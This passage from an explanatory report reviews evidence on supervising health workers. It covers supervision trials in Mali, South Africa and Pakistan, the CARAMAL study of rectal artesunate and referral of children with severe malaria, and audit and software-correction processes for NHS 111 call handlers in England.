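The 2022 paper describes its evidence as low quality, mainly because many of the studies had a high risk of bias. The researchers initially rated randomized studies as low risk and non-randomized studies as high risk. They then raised a study's risk by one level for each safeguard it lacked, such as a complete dataset or groups that were similar at the start, and by one level for every two safeguards it described unclearly. Five of the nine comparisons behind the 10.7-point figure ended up at high or very high risk.

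The results also vary widely. The effect was 6.9 points or less in a quarter of the nine comparisons and 27.9 or more in another quarter, so the median is a poor forecast for any one program. Half of the studies that reported a follow-up time lasted six months or less. Research projects often get money and technical help that ordinary programs lack, and supervisors employed by a trial are more likely to show up. In the 2018 review, the results for supervision combined with training were skewed in a way that suggests some studies with disappointing results were never published.

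### What good supervisors did differently

Rowe and colleagues found two features associated with larger effects in the 2022 data. Effects were 8.8 to 11.5 points larger when someone supervised the supervisors, and 14.2 to 20.8 points larger when supervisors and workers solved problems together. Neither training supervisors nor giving them a checklist was clearly associated with results. Yet supervisors in Madagascar, Malawi and Mali all work from observation checklists, according to *Experiences in Improving the Quality of Community-Based Fever Management* (2024).

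These comparisons are weaker evidence than the trials they draw on. Nobody randomly assigned supervisors to solve problems or use checklists, and a program that supervises its supervisors is probably better run in other ways. The researchers tested many features, accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance, and did not correct for the number of tests. They describe this as screening hypotheses. Checklists may still help, since their estimated effects were positive, at 4 to 6 points, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

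Supervision also helped less where workers already performed well. Each additional point of baseline performance reduced the effect by 0.09 to 0.23 points, so a nurse who starts at 80% would gain about 4 to 9 points less than one who starts at 40%. This difference supports the advice from Benin to concentrate on weak performers.

The effect of visit frequency is harder to judge. Across the studies of professional staff, each extra visit was associated with an effect 0.4 to 1.5 points smaller. This could well be chance, or supervisors may visit struggling clinics more often. In *The evolution of supportive supervision in low‑ and middle‑income countries*, Shorbaji, Shedul and colleagues (2026) describe a family planning program in Brazil that cut its visits from monthly to quarterly without harming its services.

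*Systematic review of performance-enhancing health worker supervision approaches* (Deussom, Mwarey and colleagues, 2022) included only studies with positive results. Productivity and performance rose in 23 of 31 programs with monthly visits and in one of four with quarterly visits. These figures seem to favor frequent visits, but they leave out any monthly program that failed, and four quarterly programs are too few for a comparison.

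### What a visit costs

A supervisory visit cost a median of $46 per professional health worker in the 2022 analysis. Only five studies gave enough information to calculate this cost, which ranged from $10 to $343. The only figure for lay workers was $77, from Paraguay in 1992. At $46 a visit, Pakistan's plan of two visits a month to 90,000 workers would cost about $100 million a year, but this is a rough guess because the costs varied so widely.

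The cost-effectiveness of a visit depends on how many patients the worker sees. Suppose four visits a year cost $184 in total and produce the median gain of 10.7 percentage points, which lasts all year. A nurse with 300 patients would treat 32 more of them correctly, at about $6 each. A CHW who sees 50 sick children would treat about five more correctly, at about $34 each. The supervisor's trip costs as much for the CHW as for the nurse, and the CHW probably lives farther away.

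Some programs save money by having CHWs supervise one another. In a Ugandan pilot that Shorbaji and colleagues describe, peer supervision cost $176 per worker a year, compared with $273 for the standard arrangement, and fewer workers left. Performance was also slightly better. For example, the rate of on-time visits to new mothers was 34% with peer supervisors and 32% without.

### How little is known about lay workers

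Almost all of this evidence concerns nurses, doctors and other professionals. Only four eligible studies tested supervision strategies for lay workers. Three had a high risk of bias, and the results varied so widely that Rowe and colleagues did not estimate the effect. Planners who expect a 10-point gain from supervising CHWs are relying on results from people with years more schooling. This can be misleading. Training alone, for example, produced a gain of 10.3 points among professionals but only 2.4 among lay workers. CHWs may need more help after training than nurses do, but this has not been tested.

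One study with a low risk of bias directly compared two supervision schedules for lay workers, and monthly supervision beat supervision every two months by 7.5 points. The workers were primary school teachers in Ghana who treated pupils' malaria, so it is a stretch to apply the result to CHWs who visit homes and deal with several diseases.

The same project also tried supplying the drug in ready-made packs. Afenyadu, Agyepong and colleagues (2005), in *Improving access to early treatment of malaria*, report that the teachers gave the right treatment in 75% of the cases they had correctly diagnosed before the packs were introduced, and in 97% afterwards. Patients also kept taking the drug properly, even though supervision of the teachers had declined. The packs were introduced in a later, larger phase of the project, so other things may have changed too. Still, the gain of 22 points is about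 three times what the extra visits achieved. If workers keep making the same dosing mistake, changing the packet may be cheaper than sending someone to correct them.

Two randomized trials in Pakistan show how confusing the results for lay workers can be. Aftab and colleagues trained supervisors of Lady Health Workers to give written feedback on cards, in the district of Badin in 2015 and in Mirpur Khas in 2019. Independent evaluators tested whether the workers could count a child's breaths correctly:

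| District | With written feedback | Without | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badin | 12% → 44% | 4% → 48% | −12 points |
| Mirpur Khas | 46% → 76% | 47% → 9% | +68 points |

In Badin, workers without the feedback cards improved more at counting breaths. In Mirpur Khas the cards' effect appears very large, but more than half of it comes from a drop in the control group, from 47% to 9%, that feedback given to other workers can hardly explain. The first tests in each trial involved only 25 to 30 workers per group. Results this unstable are weak evidence about breath counting, though workers with the cards did better at classifying diarrhoea in both districts.

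A more basic problem in the trials was that many supervisors could not count breaths correctly themselves, so they could not correct a worker's miscount, however often they visited. Before the training, only 18% of the supervisors tested in Badin's intervention group and 42% in Mirpur Khas's could count correctly. After the training, 80% and 88% could.

### A dashboard in Mali

A trial in Mali tested an addition to supervision that was already frequent. It took place in Yirimadio, an area of about 163,500 people on the edge of the capital, Bamako, with 150 community health workers (CHWs). The CHWs went door to door for at least two hours a day looking for sick people, and earned about $70 a month for this part-time work. Eight supervisors, hired only to supervise, each oversaw 15 to 20 CHWs.

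Once a month the supervisor spent about three hours on each CHW. She first visited families without the CHW and asked how often the CHW came and what she did. She then watched the CHW work for at least an hour, and the two met privately for about 45 minutes to discuss the CHW's strengths and weaknesses. The supervisor and CHWs also met as a group for about two hours every week. With 15 to 20 CHWs, this adds up to about 55 to 70 hours a month before travel, which is more than a nurse with her own clinic to run could spare.

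Whidden, Kayentao and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Community Health Worker performance by using a personalised feedback dashboard*, randomly assigned 148 of the CHWs to have these monthly sessions with or without a dashboard. This was a printed sheet with three figures for the CHW's previous month, next to those of the best-performing CHW: the number of homes visited, the share of sick children under five treated within 24 hours of their first symptoms, and the share treated without any of 23 possible errors of protocol. The other CHWs got the same visits and advice, without the numbers. The researchers compared the three months before the dashboard arrived in January 2016 with the six months after:

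| Measure | With dashboard | Without dashboard | Estimated effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home visits per month | 295 → 544 | 292 → 501 | 40 more visits (4 to 76) |
| Sick children treated within 24 hours | 71% → 87% | 71% → 83% | 4.2 points (−2.4 to 10.8) |
| Sick children treated without error | 52% → 71% | 49% → 63% | 4.6 points (−1.6 to 10.7) |

The dashboard raised the number of visits by about 8%. Its estimated effects on speed and quality were positive but could be due to chance. Shorbaji and colleagues credit it with a 6.19-point gain in quality, but that figure is the average gap between the two groups over all nine months, including the three before anyone had seen a dashboard. It makes sense that visits responded most, because a CHW who learns that a colleague visits more homes can start her day earlier, but learning that she makes mistakes doesn't show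 her how to avoid them.

The comparison may understate the effect of the dashboards. The same supervisors worked with both groups. They learned from the dashboards which errors were common and could share this with everyone at the weekly meetings. CHWs who never got a dashboard told interviewers that just the idea of one motivated them. Printing delays in the later months also left supervisors less time for their visits.

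Both groups improved by much more than the difference between them. Treatment without error rose from 50% to 67% across all the CHWs, and monthly home visits rose from 294 to 522. The trial can't show whether intensive supervision caused these gains, because every group received it. Half of the CHWs were also new recruits, who would have improved with practice under almost any supervisor. The improvement levelled off during the trial.

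The quality score came from forms that the CHWs filled in themselves, so, as with the registers in Benin, a miscounted breath would not show up. Each month supervisors phoned two households and one patient's family per CHW to confirm that the visits had taken place, and they found no invented data. CHWs were also marked down for things they could not control. When the whole country ran out of zinc, which children with diarrhoea should get, every case of diarrhoea treated without it was scored as an error, even though a supervisor who knew about the shortage could have allowed for it.

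Other trials of digital tools had similarly modest results. In a trial in Niger cited by Shorbaji and colleagues, a smartphone app for CHWs improved their checks for danger signs but raised overall quality scores by only 3.4 points. Newer tools use AI to help supervisors. In Zanzibar, a chatbot reads the month's health data, points out trends such as a rise in diarrhoea, and drafts an agenda for the supervisor's meeting with CHWs. D-tree, the organization behind the chatbot, reports in *The chatbot changing community health supervision in Zanzibar* that 95% of the supervisors in a pilot felt more confident about answering questions accurately, but it does not report whether their answers were accurate.

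### Regular visits without better health in South Africa

A larger trial in rural South Africa tested whether supervision improves the health of the people CHWs visit. Rotheram-Borus, le Roux and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of supervision on community health workers' effectiveness with households*, randomized eight clinics whose CHWs were supposed to visit pregnant women and new mothers at home. All the CHWs took the same month of training. At four clinics, they kept their usual government supervision, with no checks in the field. At the other four, experienced supervisors from a charity, Philani, dropped in on home visits unannounced about every two weeks, and the CHWs logged each visit on a phone that recorded their location. Supervising 20 CHWs this way took two supervisors, a car and a driver.

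The supervision made CHWs far more likely to visit mothers. Three months after the birth, 71% of mothers in the supervised areas said a CHW had visited them, compared with 7% in the other areas. There was much less evidence that the supervision improved health. The researchers followed about 800 mothers and their children for two years and measured 13 outcomes, from breastfeeding to stunted growth. They had decided beforehand that at least three had to show a statistically significant benefit. The only one that did was among mothers with HIV, who reported taking their medicine more reliably.

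This result is disappointing, but it doesn't quite show that supervision is useless. Eleven of the 13 outcomes leaned in favor of the supervised clinics, where 49% of mothers breastfed for six months, compared with 40% at the other clinics. With only eight clinics, the trial could easily have missed modest benefits. Depression and drinking during pregnancy were also much rarer than the researchers had expected, which left CHWs less to improve.

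Rotheram-Borus and colleagues put much of the blame on recruitment. In earlier trials where Philani's home visits had helped mothers and children, the charity chose its own CHWs, watched them through months of probation and kept only the good ones. Here the government had hired the CHWs years earlier, mostly to work in clinics, and then sent them to visit homes. Philani's supervisors could see on the portal when a CHW was not out on her rounds, and they would phone or go to find her. If she still did not work, they could only report her to the health department, which alone could dismiss her.

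## Referral of children with severe malaria in three African countries

A CHW can follow the algorithm exactly and the child can still die, because the algorithm tells CHWs to refer the sickest children elsewhere. Most of the families referred in the Rwandan tablet trial never completed the trip. The CARAMAL project (Community Access to Rectal Artesunate for Malaria) gives a fuller account of what happens after a referral. Between 2018 and 2020, its researchers followed thousands of children with signs of severe malaria in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Nigeria and Uganda for four weeks after they first saw a health worker.

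### A first dose to gain time

Severe malaria can kill a child within hours. A child who is unconscious or vomiting cannot swallow tablets, and CHWs do not give injections. They can, however, place a capsule of artesunate, a fast-acting malaria drug, in the child's rectum. The full rule has four steps:

1. The CHW finds a danger sign, such as convulsions, in a child with fever.
2. The CHW gives one dose of rectal artesunate, which is one capsule for a child under three and two for an older child.
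3. The CHW refers the child immediately to a facility that can treat severe malaria.
4. Staff there inject artesunate for at least 24 hours, then give a three-day course of artemisinin-based combination therapy (ACT), the standard malaria tablets.

The rectal dose kills most of the parasites but not all of them, so the child still needs the rest of the treatment.

The main evidence for rectal artesunate is a randomized trial in Bangladesh, Ghana and Tanzania, published in 2009. The trial enrolled nearly 18,000 patients, according to *Pre-referral rectal artesunate in severe malaria* (Hirji and Premji, 2011), a critique that calls the trial flawed. Among children under six, the drug lowered the risk of death by 26% compared with a placebo (95% confidence interval 7% to 41%). It roughly halved the risk of death or permanent disability among children who took more than six hours to reach a facility.

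Watson, Peto and White (2023), who defend the drug, acknowledge in *The CARAMAL study could not assess the effectiveness of rectal artesunate* that the trial's benefit was not statistically significant across all patients. They also note that the result for late arrivals comes from a subgroup chosen after the trial. WHO's *The use of rectal artesunate as a pre-referral treatment* (2022) describes the trial's patients as having assured referral and a high quality of care, which most sick children lack. CARAMAL's researchers wanted to know whether the drug would save lives in ordinary health services.

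### What happened to 6,286 children

Local health authorities, with help from UNICEF, began supplying the drug to CHWs and primary health centers in the spring of 2019. The researchers enrolled children for 8 to 10 months beforehand and 15 to 17 months afterwards. They stationed nurses at referral facilities to record the treatment children received, and interviewers visited each family 28 days after the first consultation.

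*Effectiveness of rectal artesunate as pre-referral treatment for severe malaria in children* (Hetzel, Okitawutshu and colleagues, 2022) reports the main results for 6,286 children under five who had a danger sign and a positive malaria test. CHWs enrolled all the Ugandan children and about half of the Nigerian ones, but only 4% of those in the DRC. The DRC results therefore mostly concern referrals from small health centers.

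| | DRC | Nigeria | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children in the analysis | 2,011 | 589 | 3,686 |
| Received rectal artesunate, once it was available | 88% | 52% | 70% |
| Reached a designated referral facility | 65% | 41% | 57% |
| Of those with treatment data after referral, received both an injection and ACT | 64% | 0% | 46% |
| Died within 28 days, before the drug's introduction | 6.6% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
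| Died within 28 days, after its introduction | 6.7% | 16.1% | 0.7% |

The Ugandan treatment figure relies on caregivers' memories, because the study nurses could not cover every facility there.

Hospitals gave most children with severe malaria an injection, but many children left without the tablets that should follow it, artemisinin-based combination therapy (ACT). *Health worker compliance with severe malaria treatment guidelines* (Signorell, Awor and colleagues, 2023) examined the care of 7,983 children admitted with severe malaria, including many who had come without a referral. At least 84% in each country got an injection, but only 50% in the DRC, 45% in Uganda and 3% in Nigeria also got any ACT before they left. In Nigeria and Uganda, staff sent more than half of the children home with a prescription for the tablets, and the researchers could not tell how many families bought them.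 Among the Nigerian children who were still sick on day 28, 88% tested positive for malaria.

Deaths did not fall in any of the three countries. In Nigeria, 19.7% of the children who received rectal artesunate died, compared with 7.7% of those who did not. The gap was much smaller in the DRC (7.0% and 5.7%). In Uganda, the children who received the drug were slightly less likely to die (0.4% and 0.6%), and less likely to be dead or sick after four weeks. In the DRC, nearly three-quarters of the deaths took place inside a health facility, so reaching one did not ensure survival.

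### The dispute over the deaths

WHO saw the results before publication and reacted quickly. In a January 2022 note, it advised countries that had not yet introduced rectal artesunate to wait, and asked the others to stop expanding its use and review every step from diagnosis to the last tablet. It warned of possible harm, and of drug resistance if children got artesunate without ACT. WHO also stated that fewer than 10% of the children had completed the full treatment. That is hard to reconcile with the results published later, in which 45% of the children in the DRC who received rectal artesunate went on to get both an injection and ACT. Sales of the drug more than halved, partly because of WHO's note, according to the workshop report *Severe malaria intervention status in Nigeria*.

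Watson and colleagues object that an observational study could not show the drug's effect. In Nigeria, CHWs enrolled 72% of the children before the drug was introduced but only 42% afterwards, partly because a strike had delayed enrollment at the health centers, which saw sicker children. Over the whole study, 18.5% of the Nigerian children from health centers died, compared with 5.7% of those from CHWs. At those rates, the shift toward health centers alone would raise the share who died from about 9% to 13%. That explains only part of the increase, since deaths rose in both groups, but the COVID-19 pandemic also disrupted care during the later period.

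Health workers may also have saved a scarce drug for the sickest children. In Nigeria, 78% of the children who received it had a history of convulsions, compared with 60% of those who did not receive it. Watson and colleagues find it implausible that a drug known to kill malaria parasites would double deaths within 48 hours, and selective use is a simpler explanation.

Their third criticism concerns the DRC, where Hetzel and colleagues had reported that the drug was associated with three times the odds of death. That estimate adjusted for whether the child reached a facility and what treatment followed. Both happen after the first dose, and a child who died on the way was not counted as having arrived. Without this adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.96 (confidence interval 0.88 to 4.35), so the association could be due to chance.

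Hetzel, Okitawutshu and colleagues concede in their reply, *Pre-referral rectal artesunate is no “magic bullet” in weak health systems* (2023), that the adjustment inflated the Congolese figure. They say they never blamed the drug for the deaths. They think it could do little good when so many children never reached a hospital and hospitals treated them badly, and they doubt that any bias was large enough to hide a substantial benefit. They cannot show this, because the study had only crude measures of how sick each child was. CARAMAL therefore provides little evidence on whether rectal artesunate works. Its figures on arrival and treatment are more trustworthy because they do not depend on a comparison between groups, and Watson and colleagues accept that the study is informative about referral.

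The two sides still disagree about places where referral hardly works. *Rectal artesunate suppositories for the pre-referral treatment of suspected severe malaria* (Watson et al., 2023) argues that these places need the drug most. It estimates that one dose cuts the number of parasites about 10,000-fold in two days, and that the surviving parasites would take another eight days to become life-threatening again. Many children could swallow ACT well before then, and a CHW could supply it. But the paper also estimates that even at experienced research centers, about a third of children diagnosed with severe malaria have some other illness, most likely a bacterial infection. Artesunate does nothing for those children, and nobody has a suitable antibiotic that CHWs could give rectally.

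WHO softened its position after an independent review. *WHO Update on Rectal Artesunate for Pre-referral Treatment in Children* (Olumese, 2023) reports that the reviewers found biases that made CARAMAL's results on deaths and referral hard to interpret. WHO now asks countries using or considering the drug to train and supply their CHWs, provide rapid transfer and make sure that hospitals complete the treatment. Its October 2023 malaria guidelines (WHO, 2023) strongly recommend rectal artesunate followed by immediate referral where injections are unavailable. If referral is impossible, Olumese's slides advise, based on expert opinion, repeating the rectal dose until the child can swallow, then giving a full course of ACT. Watson and colleagues complain that requiring a working referral system still keeps the drug out of the remote areas where most malaria deaths occur.

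Results from Zambia provide some evidence for WHO's approach. Olumese reports that the death rate in two districts fell from 3.1% to well under 1% when a program introduced the drug together with other support. Because these were introduced together, the results can't show how much of the improvement came from the drug.

### Why families do not complete the trip

Distance strongly affected whether children reached a referral facility. Brunner, Omoluabi and colleagues (2022), in *Prereferral rectal artesunate and referral completion among children with suspected severe malaria*, estimated each family's travel time to the nearest one. In Nigeria, 82% of children who lived less than 15 minutes away arrived, compared with 19% of those an hour or more away. In the DRC, the figures were 83% and 35%. Caregivers also often cited cost as a barrier.

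Only 16% of Nigerian children referred by CHWs reached a referral facility, compared with 84% of those referred by health centers. Nigeria places its CHWs in villages that are far from a clinic or cut off by bad roads and rivers, so their referrals are least likely to succeed where they are most needed. Among children referred by CHWs, completion rose from 6% before the introduction of rectal artesunate to 24% afterwards. Brunner and colleagues think free emergency transport, which began in July 2019, helped.

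An effective first dose can also make an expensive trip seem less urgent, because the child's fever drops while the family is still looking for money or a vehicle. At Nigerian health centers, 75% of the children who received rectal artesunate completed the referral, compared with 95% of those who did not receive it in the same period. *Adherence to the referral advice after introduction of rectal artesunate* (Mvumbi, Musau and colleagues, 2019), an earlier Congolese study, reported 84% and 94%. But the evidence that the drug itself keeps families at home is mixed. In the DRC and Uganda, CARAMAL found no significant difference in referral completion between children who received the drug and those who did not once it was available.

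Earlier research had reported higher rates of completed referral. *Compliance With Referral Advice After Treatment With Prereferral Rectal Artesunate* found that 90% of 179 treated children in three African countries completed their referral. Brunner and colleagues point out that earlier studies counted a visit to the nearest health facility as a completed referral, even if it could not treat severe malaria, while CARAMAL counted only visits to designated referral facilities. In Uganda, 29% of the children went to providers outside the public system, where some may have received adequate care.

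Some families who stayed home may also have judged correctly. In the DRC, the odds of dying were a fifth as high for children who did not complete the referral as for those who arrived promptly. Parents had less reason to travel if their child was recovering than if the child was getting worse, so this difference doesn't mean that the hospitals were making children sicker.

### How losses compound

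For a referral to succeed, the worker must recognize the danger sign and tell the family to go, the family must make the journey, and the facility must treat the child properly. CARAMAL measured whether families made the journey and how facilities treated the children. It could not count children whose danger signs a worker had missed, because they never entered the study.

Suppose that 1,000 children with a danger sign visit a health worker, who recognizes the sign in 80% of them and refers 90% of those. Both percentages are assumptions. As in the Congolese results, 65% of the referred children then reach a facility, and 64% of those get both an injection and ACT.

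1,000 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.64 ≈ 300 children

Each step works for most children, yet 700 of the 1,000 do not get the full treatment. If workers recognized every danger sign, the number treated would rise to about 374. If hospitals gave both drugs to every child who arrived, it would rise to 468. The calculation assumes that a child's chance of completing one step does not depend on the other steps. This is only roughly true, since sicker children may be easier to recognize and more likely to travel.

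None of the referred children whom the study nurses followed in Nigeria got ACT in the hospital. At that rate, improving only CHWs' detection of danger signs would send these hospitals more children, but none would complete treatment. Large hospitals can also fail to treat children correctly. *Parenteral artesunate compliance and hospital outcomes in children under five* found that only 57% of children with suspected severe malaria at a children's hospital in Freetown, Sierra Leone, got the right doses of artesunate on schedule in 2024. A chatbot that correctly tells a parent to go to the hospital has no more control over the journey or the treatment than a CHW does.

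A referral system also needs a way to inform the CHW whether the child arrived. CARAMAL's researchers knew which children had arrived because they had nurses in the hospitals and interviewers who visited the homes. A CHW without such help may not find out that a family never left the village. Brunner and colleagues recommend that CHWs follow severely sick children closely, at home if necessary, and continue treatment if the family cannot or will not travel. To do that in time, the CHW needs to hear within a day or so that the child has not arrived.

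## Audit of call handlers at NHS 111 in England

NHS 111, England's free telephone line for urgent health problems that are not life-threatening, records its calls. An auditor can therefore hear what a call handler asked and what the caller replied, which is better evidence than a CHW's recording form. The call handlers have no clinical qualification. The opposition's health spokeswoman said in a House of Commons debate that some had as little as six weeks of training (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 26th January 2016*, 2016). The service receives more than 50,000 calls a day, according to *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025).

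### From the first question to the callback

Handlers use NHS Pathways, software made up of linked algorithms. It displays a question, the handler asks the caller and enters the answer, and the answer determines what comes next. The result is a disposition, which states what kind of care the patient needs and how soon, such as an emergency department within an hour. The software does not diagnose. As NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways Clinical Enquiries Management Process* explains, its questions run from life-threatening problems to less urgent ones. A handler therefore asks first about anything that would require an ambulance, and advises care at home only when the answers suggest nothing more serious. The CHW's check for danger signs follows the same logic, but the CHW can look at the child. If Carlos's mother phoned 111, the handler would have only her description of his breathing.

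Nurses and paramedics also work in the call centers. They can advise a handler during a call or take it over, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*. Unlike handlers, they may also depart from the algorithm when their own knowledge gives them reason to.

Sexton and colleagues report that handlers send about 24% of callers straight to emergency care, refer 8% to services such as a family doctor (GP), dentist or pharmacy, and advise 15% to look after themselves. About half of all calls go to an urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically phones the patient back and repeats the triage. This second triage is close to prior review. For most other callers, the handler's decision stands, and the service relies on audit to find mistakes.

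### Three calls a month

*Telephone Triage Audit and Practice Development* (2025) is the audit policy of one ambulance trust, South East Coast (SECAmb). It covers staff who triage calls to 111 and to the emergency number, 999, and divides them into two tiers. Tier One is for new staff in their first six months of independent work, people with persistent or significant performance problems, and part-timers, who the trust assumes take fewer than 200 calls a month. Each should have one recorded call and five live calls audited a month. In a live audit, the auditor listens in and watches the handler's screen. If shift patterns or exceptional demand rule out live audits, the auditor checks five recordings instead.

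Tier Two is for staff who consistently perform safely and effectively. Each month they have one recorded audit and two live audits, or three recorded audits if live ones are impossible. Line managers review the tiers every month and can return someone to Tier One after a failed audit.

The sample is small in either tier. A full-time handler in Tier Two takes at least 200 calls a month, so three audits cover at most 1.5% of the handler's calls. A new handler who takes 200 calls has 3% audited, and an experienced one who takes 400 has 0.75%. Auditing three calls may reveal a habit, such as reading out questions too fast for callers to follow, but will usually miss a dangerous mistake that a handler makes once in a hundred calls. The trust partly makes up for this by choosing some calls for their risk. In certain months auditors draw calls at random from one category, such as chest pain or cardiac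 arrest, and managers and investigators can request audits of particular calls.

During a live audit, an auditor who hears something that puts the patient in imminent danger must intervene at once, taking over the call if necessary, and the handler fails the audit. A handler also fails by missing four or more competencies, by missing one that the policy singles out, or by giving the auditor any concern about safety. Live audits are not scored, but they identify areas for the handler to work on.

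Recordings may give a truer picture of everyday work than listening live. Handlers who know that an auditor is listening may take more care, as the observed health workers in Benin did, but they cannot change a call that has already ended.

A recorded call passes with a score of 86% or more. The auditor sorts the failures by risk:

| Risk | What the auditor found | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Several steps only partly done, but the call was safe enough | Feedback when the handler is next available |
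| Medium | Steps partly done or missed; the handler seems safe on most calls | Urgent feedback in person, by the start of the next shift |
| High | Unsafe triage or very poor treatment of the caller, raising doubts about whether the handler should continue taking calls | Immediate escalation to a senior manager, feedback on the same or next shift, and a support plan |

Under this policy, even a high-risk failure does not automatically take the handler off the phones. The line manager reviews the handler's shifts, and named people are responsible for each step of the support plan. The trust wants the process to be free of blame because it believes fear and anxiety block learning.

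Every auditor attends a quarterly "levelling" session to make scoring consistent between auditors, because a pass mark means little if one auditor would give a call 90% and another 80%. A manager or colleague also checks one audit a month by each auditor who spends much of their time auditing. This is a sensible precaution because supervisors can lack the skills they assess, like the supervisors in Pakistan who could not count breaths themselves.

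A handler who disputes a failed audit can listen to the call again and discuss it with the auditor, then with the line manager. If they still cannot agree, the manager must lodge an appeal. Two experienced auditors who had no part in the first audit rescore the call, and a practice development manager makes the final decision. The original score stands if the new one is within 10 marks of it and on the same side of the pass mark. A change from 80% to 84% would make no difference, but a change from 84% to 88% would turn a fail into a pass. Handlers cannot appeal against a pass, so appeals expose only auditors who are too harsh, and lenient ones have to be found through levelling.

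Audit results also affect how much independence a handler gets. As of November 2023, NHS England's *Support for NHS 111 health advisor homeworking* required handlers working from home to be in Tier Two and to have immediate access to senior staff or clinicians. The national license for NHS Pathways had recently given providers more discretion over whom to move into Tier Two. This discretion helps a service that struggles to recruit, but it may make Tier Two a weaker guarantee that a handler can work safely out of a supervisor's sight.

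Audits required by a written policy may not take place, as the missed visits in Benin showed. CQC, which regulates health care in England, warned the ambulance trust that ran 111 in the South West that it did too little to monitor its staff or audit their calls. At one point during the inspection, each of the trust's call centers had only one clinical adviser immediately available.

### Correcting the algorithm

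Auditors score a call on whether the handler used the software in the approved way. A handler who asks every question properly and enters every answer correctly should pass, even if the software recommends too little care. NHS Digital describes a separate process for software errors like this. Every provider that uses NHS Pathways must report serious incidents, near misses and coroners' findings that involve the software, in a log that all the other providers can read.

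The provider gives each report a priority, which the NHS Pathways team reviews. Priority 1 is for cases with a high risk of death, permanent harm or serious reversible harm, in which the software may be a root cause and a fix or workaround is needed within 24 hours. Priority 2 covers the same kinds of harm when a change to the software could reduce the risk but is less urgent. At least two doctors and two nurses or paramedics discuss every report.

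If the team sees a need for change, it studies the medical evidence, data on what happened to patients after triage, and possible side effects, such as longer calls or more demand for ambulances. A national group of senior clinicians, most of them from the medical royal colleges, provides independent oversight. Staff check the new version's logic and test it on scenarios, and a few providers use it on real calls before its general release. A mistake in a new release would be far more dangerous than one in audit feedback, because a release can change calls all over the country, while the feedback changes how one handler takes the next call.

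Both processes work better when someone finds out what happened to the patient. Durkin (2014), in *NHS 111 Quality and Safety Report*, found that "end-to-end" reviews, which follow a patient through every service involved, helped staff learn. But many areas had stopped them because confidentiality rules kept services from sharing named patients' data. Areas that continued often reviewed complaints, because consent was easier to get. If 111 undertriaged a patient and the family did not complain, the error could easily go unnoticed. Durkin also found confusion over who should enforce the terms of the NHS Pathways license, and many unfilled posts in the team that maintained the software.

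### The death of William Mead

William Mead, a 12-month-old from Cornwall, died of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, on 14 December 2014. BBC News' *The wider lessons of William's death* reports that he had been ill for six to eight weeks and that GPs had seen him six times. Two days before he died, a GP examined him but did not take his heart rate, which would probably have been high enough to prompt a referral.

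On the Saturday, the day before William died, his mother phoned 111. In The Independent's *Melissa Mead baby William's fate was sealed*, she recalls being told that his condition was not urgent and that someone would call back within six hours. A doctor from the out-of-hours service rang after three hours. William was asleep, and the doctor advised leaving him until the morning. His parents found him dead shortly after eight.

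NHS England's investigators concluded that the handler should have asked more questions and passed the call to a nurse or doctor immediately. They did not accuse the handler of serious failings, because handlers lack clinical training. They also blamed the software. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, quotes their finding that it had "limited sensitivity to red flags relating to sepsis". The software missed warning signs such as a sudden drop in temperature, and its structured questions did not easily pick up subtle changes in a child who was getting worse.

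The criticism of the handler conflicts somewhat with the instructions handlers receive. The health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told the Commons in a debate transcribed by Parallel Parliament that call handlers learn not to deviate from their script, yet the investigators wanted them to know when to probe further. An auditor who judged the call by the script alone might have passed it. The error therefore can't be clearly attributed to either the worker or the algorithm, because the software depended on an untrained person to notice when its questions were not enough.

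BBC News' *NHS 111 'missed chances to save sepsis baby William Mead'* reports that investigators thought a doctor or nurse on the line would probably have recognized from William's cries that he was in distress. That is plausible, but several doctors had already missed how ill he was, and another missed it on the phone that night. The doctor on the phone could not see William's medical records, and might have insisted on examining him if they had been available. Passing a call to a clinician is less useful if the clinician knows no more about the patient than the handler does.

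NHS England's *Response to the Recommendations in the William Mead Root Cause Analysis* (2016) sets out three changes to the software, for release from 9 May 2016:

- For babies and toddlers, a new question would establish whether the child was severely ill and had cold hands or feet.
- If a child under one was cool, cold or clammy with no other symptoms, the software could recommend nothing less urgent than an emergency department within an hour.
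- If a child aged one to five seemed confused, the minimum would be urgent primary care within two hours.

The last two work like the danger signs in the CHW's booklet. William, at 12 months, was just too old for the rule about cold or clammy babies. The software changes came almost 17 months after his death. NHS England also arranged for handlers to pass more calls to clinicians early, and the South West's ambulance trust began training its handlers to ask probing questions.

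Coroners have continued to raise concerns about the algorithms. Patient Safety Learning's *Prevention of future deaths Sebastian Hibberd* (2019) is about a six-year-old who died after one part of his bowel slid inside another. The coroner warned that unless NHS Pathways changed, it would not give handlers enough help to recognize an acutely ill child.

In the *Theo Tuikubulau Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), a coroner examined the death from sepsis of a three-year-old whose mother had called both 111 and 999. Evidence at the inquest indicated that a call about breathing problems was likely to get a different ambulance response under NHS Pathways than under another triage system. Only about half of England's ambulance services use NHS Pathways. Two handlers using different systems could therefore each follow their software perfectly and pass their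 audits, but send different help to the same child.

### How often 111 misjudges the urgency

Cases that reach a coroner cannot show how common undertriage is. Sexton and colleagues linked 98,946 calls in northwest England, from April 2019 to October 2020, to hospital records for the following 24 hours. A handler and then a clinician had triaged every patient, so the researchers could compare their decisions:

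| | Handler | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Patients judged to need care within 2 hours | 71% | 20% |
| Of those, share who went to an emergency department | 21% | 46% |
| Of all patients who went to an emergency department, share judged to need care within 6 hours | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Of all patients admitted to hospital, share judged to need care within 6 hours | 94.1% | 81.5% |

Handlers rated many calls as more urgent than they were, but they missed fewer patients who ended up in hospital than clinicians did. In earlier work on the same calls, clinicians lowered the urgency of 74% and raised it for about 12%. The first comparison in the table is biased in the clinicians' favor because they gave the last advice. If a clinician told a patient to go to an emergency department, the patient was likely to go, and the visit then counted as a correct prediction.

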